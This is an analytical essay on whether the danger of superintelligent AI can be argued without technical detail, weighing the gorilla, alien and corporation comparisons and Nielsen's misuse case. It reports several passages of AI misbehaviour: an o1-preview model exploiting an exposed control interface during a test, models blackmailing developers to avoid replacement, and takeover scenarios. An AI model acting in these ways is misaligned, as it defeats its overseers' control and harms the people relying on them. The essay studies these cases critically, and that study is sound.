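# Can the risks of building superintelligent AI be established without technical argument?

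## What the question asks

Superintelligence means an AI system much better than the best humans at almost all mental tasks, including planning, science and persuasion. Nobody has built one yet. Several leading AI companies openly aim to build machines that match people at all kinds of mental work. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk, that these companies will have commercial and strategic reasons not to stop there. People disagree about whether going further would be dangerous and about what sort of argument could settle the matter. Some find it obvious that making something smarter than ourselves, without knowing how to control it, is a bad idea, while others ask for a model, a proof or data.

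An exchange from 2016 shows how easily such a conversation stalls. The economist Bryan Caplan had listed hostile AI among the disasters he thought unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered with three claims and asked which of them Caplan denied. The claims were that intelligence can serve almost any goal, that machines with very different goals will find many of the same harmful means useful, and that AI could become more capable very quickly. Caplan (2016) granted, in response to the first claim, that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of that claim so "jargony" that he could not tell whether he agreed.

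Other people complain of too little detail. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, reports an AI investor's complaint that "the doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". *Deadly by Default* came from a MIRI employee with the opposite complaint, that much of the literature was "highly technical" and no short document seemed to lay out the case in words a bright high-school student could follow. A reader of *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was ready to show it to curious laypeople until it moved from informal argument to "demanding formal proof".

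The worry is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human powers, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be quite sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician and wartime colleague of Turing's, proposed a mechanism. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises it: an AI able to improve its own intelligence could enter a cycle in which each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Turing offered no model, but Wiener drew on both folk tales about wishes and a draughts program that had learned to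 beat its programmer, so plain reasoning and technical evidence were already mixed in 1960.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence, as defined above, does not require consciousness. Bales and colleagues note that the usual argument for danger requires only that a system be highly skilled at the tasks that help in gaining power. The system need not have humanlike beliefs or desires, or even a single unified thing called general intelligence. They suggest that "supercapability" would be a better label. The program AlphaGo Zero went in three days from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it far better than any human. A superintelligence would have that kind of advantage in drug design, military planning and persuasion.

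An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the related term "existential risk" in 2002. His definition, which the economist Wim Naudé quotes, also covers events that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to keep the term mainly for extinction, because most of the public argument is about that. The choice changes how much anyone has to show. If people lived on in comfort while machines made every large decision, and nobody could ever take the power back, that would be a catastrophe only under the wider definition.

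Alignment is getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Bales and colleagues describe a failure from 2016. Designers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game, but they rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them.

A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because they bring about particular outcomes. The standard example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no emotions but finds another way to win if an opponent blocks its plan. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the case for extinction risk, argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as goal-directed behaviour, so a superintelligence would almost certainly have it. Eric Drexler, an engineer whose work Bales and colleagues cite, thinks that people can build very advanced AI without goals of this kind. Anyone who claims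 that a superintelligence would be goal-directed therefore has to defend that claim, since it does not follow from the definition of superintelligence.

Much of the debate relies on two claims about goals. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine could out-think every physicist alive and use that ability only to make paperclips. This is a claim about what is possible, and by itself it doesn't show which goals a real system would end up with. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as survival and resources. An AI whose only goal was to prove theorems would still have a use for money, which buys computing power and research assistants. There are exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to do nothing, so careful versions of the claim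 cover a wide variety of goals rather than all of them.

### Three meanings of "technical"

A "technical" argument may mean one that uses mathematics, specialist concepts, or experimental results about AI systems. In practice, an argument can use one of these without the others.

The argument becomes mathematical when researchers try to prove theorems showing that AI systems will tend to seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems face five challenges, and nobody can judge that dispute without following the formal work. But an everyday argument can include arithmetic that any reader can check. For example, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

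Specialist concepts stopped Caplan. Yudkowsky's wording included the statement that "moral internalism is false", where moral internalism is roughly the view that anyone who truly sees what is right will be moved to do it. Caplan assumed that this meant much the same as the plain phrase about AIs not being automatically nice, but the meanings differ slightly. The plain phrase would be true if one clever machine in ten turned out nasty, whereas the orthogonality thesis covers almost every possible goal. A plain paraphrase can be easier to accept because it claims less.

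Sometimes, though, a technical argument can be put in plain language with very little loss. In the essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky answers people who hope for an easygoing superintelligence, one that does just enough and then stops. The technical reply is that this disposition is not "reflectively stable", meaning that a system with it might have no reason to keep it when it modifies itself or builds a successor. In plain terms, a very lazy person who could build tireless servants might find that the laziest thing to do. A reader who doesn't know the technical term can still judge whether the lazy person is a good comparison.

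Experimental results are often easy to understand but impossible to guess. Bales and colleagues describe an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2022), who trained a system to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. The system learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and it kept collecting them when the experimenters moved it to a place with no monsters. Readers can follow this result without advanced mathematics, but nobody could have established it by thinking about intelligence in general.

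A second case, which Yudkowsky quotes, comes from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. The testers had set o1-preview, an early version, to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, but the software failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to launch a new copy of the software with a command that printed the text. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that training on hard problems produces systems that push past obstacles. This is one episode, and breaking in was the assigned task, so it is better evidence of persistence than of a bad goal.

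The three also address different questions. A theorem about all possible goals may not show which goals a particular training method produces. Bales and colleagues, crediting the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, make the related point that safety will depend on the goals future systems actually have, which human intentions, training data and engineering limits will probably constrain.

### Four strengths of claim

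"AI is dangerous" can stand for at least four conclusions:

- catastrophe cannot be ruled out
- catastrophe is likely enough to act on
- catastrophe is more likely than not
- catastrophe is nearly certain unless development stops

Serious people hold each of these views. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 per cent, as Bales and colleagues report, and most people would count that as enough to act on. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not step in aggressively and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has given two different estimates. MIRI quotes him offering 10 per cent within 20 years as a reasonable number to give governments, and then saying in April 2024 that he actually thinks the risk is above 50 per cent.

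These figures are only loosely comparable, because they cover different periods and make different assumptions about what governments do. Some also combine how likely AI is to reach a given level with what happens if it does, two questions that a commenter in a Hacker News discussion of AI risk separated. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive this century could still think it would be lethal if it did. Nielsen distrusts the practice of quoting a "probability of doom", arguing that the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make and that a single number encourages fatalism about those choices.

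An argument for the weakest conclusion, that catastrophe cannot be ruled out, may do very little to support the strongest, that catastrophe is nearly certain. The weakest requires only one open path to catastrophe. An argument for the strongest must rule out every way of avoiding it, by showing that the makers will fail to give the system good goals, fail to notice in time and be unable to switch it off, and that nobody will decide to stop beforehand. These are separate claims about the world, and each needs support beyond the fact that catastrophe cannot be ruled out.

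The blogger Dynomight has published a deliberately minimal argument for AI risk. One reader objected that everything carries some risk above zero, and gave the example of breeder reactors, which make nuclear proliferation easier but also provide a huge source of energy that could limit global warming. Dynomight agreed that anyone who wants a particular policy has to compare risks with rewards, and added that the risk is "quite large" but that this "definitely is not implied by the minimal argument".

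A single premise can also shift from a weak claim to a stronger one. It is close to a truism that resources are useful for most goals, but the argument for catastrophe needs the much bigger claim that a machine would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes it in a strong enough form. A case for action, however, can succeed without near-certainty. Bales and colleagues advise readers to take the arguments as aiming at plausibility, and they note that some theorists think the risk of a disaster this large is worth studying in detail and reducing if possible, even if the disaster is unlikely.

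### Four positions

Dynomight comes closest to simply saying that the danger can be established without technical argument. Dynomight tries to find the scenario "that requires the fewest assumptions", so that a reader who doubts that machines will copy or improve themselves has no reason to reject the argument. With so few assumptions, the argument supports only the modest conclusion just described.

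Yudkowsky also thinks the danger is plain, and that most of the complexity comes from having to refute one suggested reason after another why superintelligence could be built safely. In his view, a sound technical refutation of the basic case should "simplify back into a nontechnical refutation". He defends a far stronger conclusion than Dynomight does, so he needs nontechnical reasoning to establish much more.

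Thorstad thinks that close analysis is needed and that it weakens the case for the risks. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reach a similar conclusion on engineering grounds, arguing that developers will find it easy to instil human values in an AI. Thorstad contradicts MIRI but may not contradict Dynomight, because it is consistent to say that catastrophe cannot be ruled out and that the best-known arguments fail to show it is likely.

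Nielsen believes the risk is real and should be taken very seriously, but holds that no current argument for or against it is decisive, and that the nature of the problem makes it a mistake to expect a "bulletproof" one. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, adds that many people dismiss the subject because they find a rogue machine implausible, and so overlook the danger in the power such systems would give people. In the earlier notes, he compares the debate with the one over time dilation, relativity's prediction that moving clocks run slow. That prediction was at least as counterintuitive as anything said about AI, yet physicists settled the matter remarkably quickly because the evidence was conclusive. He sees few people changing their minds about AI risk in that way, and thinks this is often a sensible response to weak evidence on both sides.

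## The short argument and the comparisons behind it

Most short arguments that building superintelligent AI is dangerous start from something familiar, such as how humans treat other animals, or something easy to picture, such as a spaceship full of geniuses. This makes them quick to follow, but it also makes it easy to accept a premise without noticing, so it helps to write each argument out in full.

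### The gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known version in *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise, by accident, to the line that led to humans. Now gorillas have only as much of a future as humans allow them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep control of their own lives in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. As premises and a conclusion:

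1. Humans are more intelligent than gorillas.
2. Because of this, the future of gorillas depends on what humans decide.
3. People may build machines that are much more intelligent than humans.
4. So the future of humans may come to depend on what those machines do.

Nearly everyone accepts that humans are cleverer than gorillas and that gorillas live at our mercy. Fewer people question whether the first fact explains the second. The short argument assumes that intelligence put us in charge, rather than our numbers, our language or the knowledge we have built up over thousands of years. It also assumes that superintelligent machines would have aims of their own, as humans did. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but it has no aims and so does not threaten our control.

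The conclusion is only that we might come to depend on the machines. Gorillas still exist, and people pay rangers to guard them. So a reader who accepts every premise has no reason yet to expect extinction, but does have reason to think that catastrophe cannot be ruled out, if a permanent loss of control counts as catastrophe. Nielsen's one-sentence summary is that chimpanzees ought to be wary of humans, so humans ought to be wary of creating more capable successors, which is about as much as the comparison can support.

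### Thirty visitors

Dynomight's essay "Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments" (2025) uses aliens instead of apes. A ship with thirty aliens on board is heading for Earth. They have no better technology than ours, they breed about as fast as humans and no more ships are coming, but each of them has an IQ of 300. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. If the aliens landed, nobody could be sure that things would go well.
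2. An AI with an IQ of 300 and all human abilities might arrive in the next few decades.
3. That AI would resemble the aliens in whatever makes the aliens worrying.
4. So nobody can be sure that the arrival of such an AI would go well.

(An IQ of 300 has no exact meaning, since the scale ranks people against each other and the cleverest of eight billion people would score about 195. Dynomight just means "far beyond any human".)

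Dynomight conjectures that people really disagree about whether such an AI could arrive, and that those who truly accept that it could are almost always at least somewhat worried. But Dynomight takes "all human abilities" to include wanting things, having relationships and making long-term plans. A reader who pictures a superb encyclopedia has not accepted that premise and may not realise it. The argument also depends on a hidden premise that the AI resembles the aliens, and most objections to the argument are really objections to that premise.

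Some readers weren't worried about the aliens. One, replying to Dynomight, thought the aliens would probably be fine for two hundred years, with the risk growing as their population approached 100,000. The reader expected that by then humans would have modified themselves and the aliens to be roughly equal in ability. Thirty aliens whose numbers doubled every 25 years would need nearly three centuries to reach 100,000. Software can multiply much faster. Dynomight agreed that fast copying would make the story more concerning, but left it out because it would increase the "surface area of disagreement". Someone might object, for example, that each copy of such an AI would need an enormous amount of computing power.

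Leaving out assumptions makes the argument harder to reject but weakens its conclusion. Dynomight thinks the risk is large enough to justify "a significant expenditure of resources", but does not rest that view on the minimal argument. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* takes a similar approach, on the grounds that arguments for extinction risk often assume "way, way too much" without making the assumptions explicit. Its title claims only "nontrivial danger", which is sensible for an argument that assumes so little.

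### Four steps and four sentences

Linchuan Zhang, who publishes as Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, drops the animals and aliens and argues from what companies are doing:

1. The largest technology companies are building AI that will outdo humans at almost every task that matters economically or militarily.
2. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world.
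3. Nobody can specify what the systems will want or verify what they will do.
4. So this could end very badly.

An ordinary reader can check part of the first step, because the heads of several companies have openly said that they aim to build superintelligent AI and have spent billions of dollars on it. The rest is a forecast about whether they will succeed. The second step rests mostly on incentives that anyone can understand. A factory owner would find an AI adviser useful, but would get more out of an AI that ran the whole factory, including logistics, hiring and managing robots. An army would often prefer a drone that plans its own attack to one that waits for a slow human.

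The third step requires more than ordinary knowledge. Linch explains that developers grow a model rather than writing down what it should do, as people used to normal software assume. They feed it several thousand libraries' worth of text until it is extremely good at predicting the next word. If someone asked this "base model" for help with their taxes, an insult would be a statistically reasonable reply. Developers then condition the model to behave like a helpful assistant. Linch thinks this works up to a point, in situations like those the model has already encountered, but doubts that it will hold once models can tell when someone is testing them and face situations unlike anything in their training.

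None of this requires mathematics, but by the definition used here it is still technical argument, put in plain language, because it concerns how AI systems are trained. It cannot be worked out from the comparison with gorillas.

For the last step, Linch describes two ways in which people might die. A superhuman AI might attack first, to stop humans from interfering or building a rival. Or people might die as a side effect, for example if data centres ran more efficiently on a much colder planet. Linch compares the second case to the deaths of bats in the first Gulf War, when nobody was fighting the bats. The machines need only be very capable and want things "slightly different from what we want"; they need not be evil or conscious. This relies on another unstated premise, that a slight difference is enough. People often want slightly different things and mostly get along, so the argument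 depends on the difference becoming lethal when one side is much stronger.

Linch also claims more in the conclusion than in the fourth step. The fourth step is that things *can* end very badly, while the conclusion is that not getting what you want is "the default outcome" of sharing the world with far more capable beings who want different things. If the third step is right, the four steps make a decent case that catastrophe is likely enough to act on. To show that it is more likely than not, Linch would also have to show that the companies' patchwork of safety training will probably fail, and Linch allows that it might just work.

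The shortest version of all comes from *KISS AI Safety*, a post that takes its name from the engineering motto "Keep It Simple, Stupid" and advises people to drop terms like "instrumental convergence" when they talk to the public. Its pitch has four sentences. In paraphrase:

1. Big companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than us.
2. Nobody understands how the machines work.
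3. The evidence so far is that they lie, cheat and manipulate.
4. If that stays true, we will lose control of our future or all die.

The spending is public knowledge. The claim that nobody understands the machines is true in one sense, since nobody can look inside a model and read off what it will do, but people do understand how to train one. The claim about lying needs evidence from experiments, such as the laboratory tests Linch cites in which models tried to blackmail developers to avoid being replaced. The last sentence has the strongest conclusion of any of these arguments, that we *will* lose control or die, and its only condition is that the machines stay as they are. It omits the conditions that the companies succeed, that a dishonest machine can beat everyone who opposes it, and that nobody stops it in time.

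The same post claims that climate change is much harder to explain, and challenges the reader to describe the greenhouse effect in four sentences. A commenter did so. Carbon dioxide lets visible light through but blocks infrared. Energy reaches the Earth mostly as light and leaves mostly as infrared. A warmer Earth gives off more energy, so the temperature rises until as much gets out as comes in. It is like water rising in a sink with a partly blocked drain. The commenter was only having fun, but the four sentences describe a mechanism, and a physicist could check each part of it. The AI pitch gives no mechanism between "they lie" and "we all die". Instead, *KISS AI Safety* appeals to what it calls an "ancient intuition" about making something too powerful to control, and suggests using the public's memory of the *Terminator* films. This may help people remember the argument, but the films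 aren't evidence that "we all die" is true.

### What the comparisons leave out

A comparison supports a prediction only if the two cases share whatever caused the outcome. Humans differ greatly in ability from gorillas, as a superintelligence would from humans, and the weaker side of such a gap has little say. But humans have a similar gap with thousands of species, and those species have fared very differently. We guard some gorillas, barely notice gnats, and, as a reader of Linch's essay pointed out, farm pigs by the billion, although pigs are among the cleverest animals. How an animal fares depends on what people want from it and whether it is in the way. So we can infer little from the comparison about how a superintelligence would treat us until we know what it wants. A reader of the magazine The Argument similarly complained that arguments from our superiority to less intelligent things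 are "extremely specific in ways that don't generalize".

The largest difference is that we design and train AI, while gorillas had no say in what humans would want. AI companies choose the training material, test each model and can withdraw one that behaves badly. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* calls the alien comparison flawed because humans can shape AI in ways they could never shape an alien civilisation. An essay on the website Big Think draws the opposite lesson. It argues that an AI trained on human writing would know our wants and motives from the moment it arrived, and that we would be terrified of a flying saucer whose crew knew that much. Both points seem right to me as far as they go. Training gives people a chance to influence the system's goals, but it also gives the system detailed knowledge of people.

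In Conitzer's short piece of fiction *Ant Aligned Humans*, people have become, in some sense, aligned with ants, and they spend their days on tasks that support the colonies. Then the ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason. The humans don't know what to do, or whether the deaths call for a response at all, so they keep supporting the remaining ants and doing their tasks well. This comparison is better than the one with gorillas in one respect, because the stronger side is trying to help. It suggests that helpfulness at particular tasks might not be enough, though a story can only raise that possibility.

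Colonisation is a different kind of case, because colonisers and colonised were equally intelligent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. He had steel, horses and guns, smallpox killed a great many of his opponents, and tens of thousands of local allies fought on his side. Nielsen observes that colonial powers often destroyed or oppressed inconvenient people out of indifference rather than malice. Small groups of newcomers have therefore overpowered large societies without needing to hate them. But colonisation is poor support for the idea that intelligence decides such contests, and better evidence that tools, disease and local allies do.

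Nobody has met visiting aliens, so Dynomight's story can only bring out what readers already believe about very intelligent strangers, and a century of invasion films has probably influenced those beliefs. In *That Alien Message the Animation*, humans are the clever side and escape from a universe that slower-witted aliens are simulating. A commenter on the film called it a poor analogy for AI risk but a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" for why very superhuman AI would be a problem if its goals were wrong. The alien stories can't show whether its goals would be wrong. People in the AI industry also make the comparison. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind" in September 2026.

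### The corporations test

Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, tried the argument on something that already exists. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, first sets out the usual case in three parts: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and such systems could take control of the future. She then replaces "superhuman AI" with "corporations":

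1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour makes money.
2. Its goals are likely to be terrible for humans. Nobody has a procedure for giving a corporation human values, and one that cares only about revenue may do well for a while, then use its influence in ways that blatantly harm society.
3. Corporations have far greater intelligence than individual people, so they will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually gather power and resources until they control the future.
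4. So the future will very likely be bad.

Grace admits that a couple of parts of the argument don't apply to corporations, but thinks the argument doesn't need them. Corporations seek power, have goals that differ from ours, and cause real problems. Yet most people don't expect corporations to end humanity, and many are broadly glad they exist. If the same reasoning leads to a conclusion hardly anyone believes, it must be missing something.

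She expects people to reply that corporations are made of humans, who can rein them in, or that corporations are not smart or coherent enough to destroy the world. She answers that these may be good reasons, but then the original argument has to include them, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

One reader of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* on the Effective Altruism Forum called the corporations argument the weakest in the essay and thought the essay would have been stronger without it. Another pointed out that Russell makes the same comparison in *Human Compatible*, so at least one person who worries about AI does not find the example of corporations reassuring. A third remarked that anyone can make a better burger than McDonald's, but hardly anyone can build an organisation as successful. That was meant as praise for corporations, but it also helps explain why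 they are less dangerous than the argument implies. Their strength comes from organising people, so a company that set out to kill everyone would need its staff to cooperate, and it would lose all its customers if it succeeded.

Investors have spent enormous sums on building corporations more capable than any one person, nobody fully understands how those corporations work, and some of them have lied, cheated and manipulated. Yet humanity has neither lost control of its future nor died out as a result. The obvious repair is to add a premise that superintelligence, unlike a corporation, could get by without people. That is a substantial claim, because today's AI depends on chip factories, power stations and the people who run them. The premise therefore needs either robots and automated industry or a machine that would wait until they exist. Linch explicitly expects AI to control robots and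 other machines, so the four steps meet this objection better than the four-sentence pitch does. Dynomight's argument still holds when applied to corporations, because nobody could have been sure they would turn out well.

Grace still guesses that enough of the open questions might resolve badly to make existential risk "a reasonable concern", but she doesn't see how anyone could come to think an existential catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

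### Is intelligence the same as power?

The gorilla problem depends on the premise that intelligence put humans in charge, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that intelligence is not a single scale on which to rank species and machines. Modern humans have much the same brains as ancient humans but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, AI is another tool that adds to human power, and people can keep control of it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations.

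Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from millions of people who shared what they learned and built things he can buy. So a machine as clever as one human, with nothing else, should do about as well as Alice, and we shouldn't expect even a somewhat cleverer one to out-invent a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

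She also looks at how much intelligence helps people today. Someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than the average person, an advantage far short of the power to take over the world. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and an AI might have none of them. If people own the AI, they get the money it earns. Grace doubts that humans are too similar in ability for these comparisons to reveal much. In chess, for example, the gap between the best and worst human players is large compared with the gap between amateur play and random moves.

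The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related objection, quoted in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He complains that pessimists treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that can be extrapolated from animals through humans to superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. He adds that abilities tend to be correlated. Researchers have found this in humans, rats and primates, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

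This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing. Alexander also mentions that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had reached its limit. But a mathematical proof needs only thought, while a task like testing a drug takes time however clever the tester is. Grace calls it an open question how far machines could surpass humans at the tasks that matter, though she guesses there is a lot of room. *Let's Talk About AI X-Risk* raises a similar doubt about whether the "superhuman persuasion" in so many scenarios really exists.

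A defender of the short argument can accept most of this and argue from many AI systems instead of a single clever machine. If human power comes from large numbers of people pooling their knowledge, a large number of AI systems could have that kind of power too. Nielsen points out that anyone who can make one such artificial mind can make a million and run each of them a thousand times faster. Together they would do as much thinking as a billion brilliant people at normal speed, far more than the Manhattan Project could draw on. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing what humanity already knows and at coordinating with each other. She accepts that systems as capable as a million modern civilisations could probably take over, but systems only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not. Where real systems will fall between the two depends on how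 much computing power there is and how much of it goes to the machines' own aims.

People may also simply hand power over. Nielsen notes that we already let guided missiles and trading algorithms act for us, and that the Soviet Union designed a system to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if its leaders were killed. *AI 2027*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, includes a scenario in which handing over power ends disastrously. As Pinker (2026) summarises it in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a superintelligence cures most diseases, ends poverty and waits until people believe it is safe. By the time it turns on them, it has factories and solar panels spread across the prairies. Pinker is sceptical of such scenarios. Still, the AI in this one gains power by being useful rather than through intelligence alone, and corporations and government advisers tend to gain theirs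 the same way.

A quicker way to close the gap is to define superintelligence as better than humans at everything that matters economically and militarily, as Linch in effect does. Then it is good at gaining power by definition. But the definition doesn't establish whether anyone will build such a thing, or whether it would be far ahead of people who have powerful AI tools of their own. In Grace's example, an AI artist would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human using the art software of late 2022. Commenters on MIRI's introduction ran into a related issue when they discussed readers who think superintelligence is impossible. One suggested arguing instead that once AI becomes at all competitive with professionals at a task, humans usually fall behind within a few years, and that it would be surprising if this pattern stopped. Another replied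 that this "substantially complicates the argument for AI takeover".

So intelligence does not lead to power as obviously as it appears to in the gorilla story. Everyday evidence is mostly against the idea that one machine somewhat cleverer than a person would gain power. It is quite plausible that millions of fast, cooperating systems would do so if people had put them in charge of factories and weapons, but that argument relies on facts about computing, industry and politics that can't be drawn from the comparison with gorillas.

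### Danger without a rogue machine

Nielsen takes a route that avoids many of these difficulties, because it does not matter on his argument whether the machines want anything. The danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it:

1. A deep understanding of nature gives people the means to do great harm as well as great good.
2. Superintelligence would greatly speed up that understanding and let people with little expertise use it.
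3. There may be some cheap, easily made technology that could kill most or all of humanity.
4. Some people would use it, or would set it off while competing for power.
5. Safety training and institutions may not stop them in time.
6. So superintelligence could lead to catastrophe even if no machine ever disobeys.

History makes the first premise easy to accept. Quantum mechanics led to modern materials, electronics and much of molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen doubts that anyone could have had those benefits without the weapons.

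People often resist the fourth premise because they think nobody really wants to end the world. Nielsen's counterexample is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult founded in 1987 that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training. Its leaders at first predicted the apocalypse, then tried to cause it. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes, and according to the historian Charles Townshend, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Most groups of this kind have been incompetent, but Nielsen worries that superintelligence would "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

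Nielsen thinks the usual response, that companies will train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, helps only for a while. Armies, open-source groups and people who dislike censorship will each want systems with different limits, and the limits are cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent. Nielsen calls alignment "intrinsically an unstable situation" because even if one aligned system refuses to help, somebody else can build another that will.

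Nielsen goes further and argues that alignment work can make things worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, and that success helped to start a race towards superintelligence. He compares a researcher who treats alignment as the whole of safety to a swimmer who sets out to build stronger arms. Stronger arms help at first, but Olympic weightlifters don't usually win swimming medals. Nielsen's claim is that controlling a superintelligence would not by itself make humanity safe from it. People misread this as saying that rogue machines will never appear, or that nobody should align AI.

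The corporations test doesn't weaken this argument, because although corporations have not ended the world, none has sold the public a cheap means of doing so. The argument also doesn't depend on the comparison with gorillas or on showing that intelligence leads to power, since the people who misuse the technology already have goals, bodies and money.

Nielsen's argument depends instead on the third premise, that a "recipe for ruin" exists for someone to find. Bostrom calls this the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen says we don't yet know of any such recipe. He sketches candidates, such as engineered viruses and very simple nuclear weapons, but doesn't show that any of them is one. He also uses "existential risk" loosely, to include events that would "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. Such an event would be an unimaginable disaster, but not by itself an existential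 catastrophe in the strict sense.

The reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that humanity will cope as it usually does, by fixing problems as they appear. People could screen orders for genetic material, watch for dangerous groups and use superintelligence for defence. This approach has worked for thousands of inventions, and he expects it to keep working in the short term. He also offers a stronger version of the objection. People in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, but laws and institutions improved instead. Nielsen doubts that institutions will continue to adapt quickly enough. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. If an expert can be that wrong about a nearly finished weapon, institutions may not have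 much warning.

This argument makes a reasonable case that catastrophe is likely enough to act on. Nielsen claims roughly that, calling the scenarios compelling enough "to warrant deep concern" despite their uncertainties. The argument needs very little theory about AI but a good deal of biology and physics. Anyone can follow it, but someone who is not a biologist, chemist or physicist will find it hard to judge how much destructive power remains to be discovered. One example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the normal molecules of life. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Researchers were pursuing some of the basic steps out of curiosity until recently, when many of them published a warning in *Science* and gave up the work.

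## Who has to prove what

The force of an argument that catastrophe cannot be ruled out depends on who has the burden of proof. If the builders of superintelligence must show that it is safe, the argument is enough to stop them. If their critics must show that it is dangerous, the argument counts for almost nothing and the builders can continue. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, called this "null hypothesis football". One side assumes the risk is zero until someone proves otherwise, the other assumes the risk is real until someone proves the machine safe, and each leaves the work to the other.

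### Two rules for a new danger

The short argument can shift the burden of proof onto the builders in four steps:

1. Building superintelligence could plausibly lead to a catastrophe.
2. Nobody could undo that catastrophe.
3. If people wait, and it turns out that the machine would have been safe, they can still build it later.
4. So anyone who wants to build it should first show that it is safe.

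Some industries already have to prove that their products are safe. A drug company has to run trials before it can sell a new medicine, and nobody else has to show that the medicine is poisonous. Yudkowsky similarly put the burden of proof on the sceptic when he asked Caplan which of three claims he denied. He was treating the danger as established until Caplan found a faulty premise.

But we let companies sell most software without proving anything first, and we usually expect someone who predicts an unprecedented disaster to explain how it would happen. The second rule is reasonable because disasters are easy to invent. Another of Alexander's readers suggested that a fleet of Vogons (the planet-demolishing aliens of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*) might be on its way, and that slowing AI down would be rash because rapid progress might be our only hope. Nobody can rule that out.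 So "plausibly" in the first step has to mean more than "not impossible", and a builder may fairly ask why this danger is more plausible than a Vogon fleet.

The third step is also weaker than it looks. Humanity can wait ten years for a cure for cancer, but many people who have cancer now would die before it arrived.

### Cowen asks for a model

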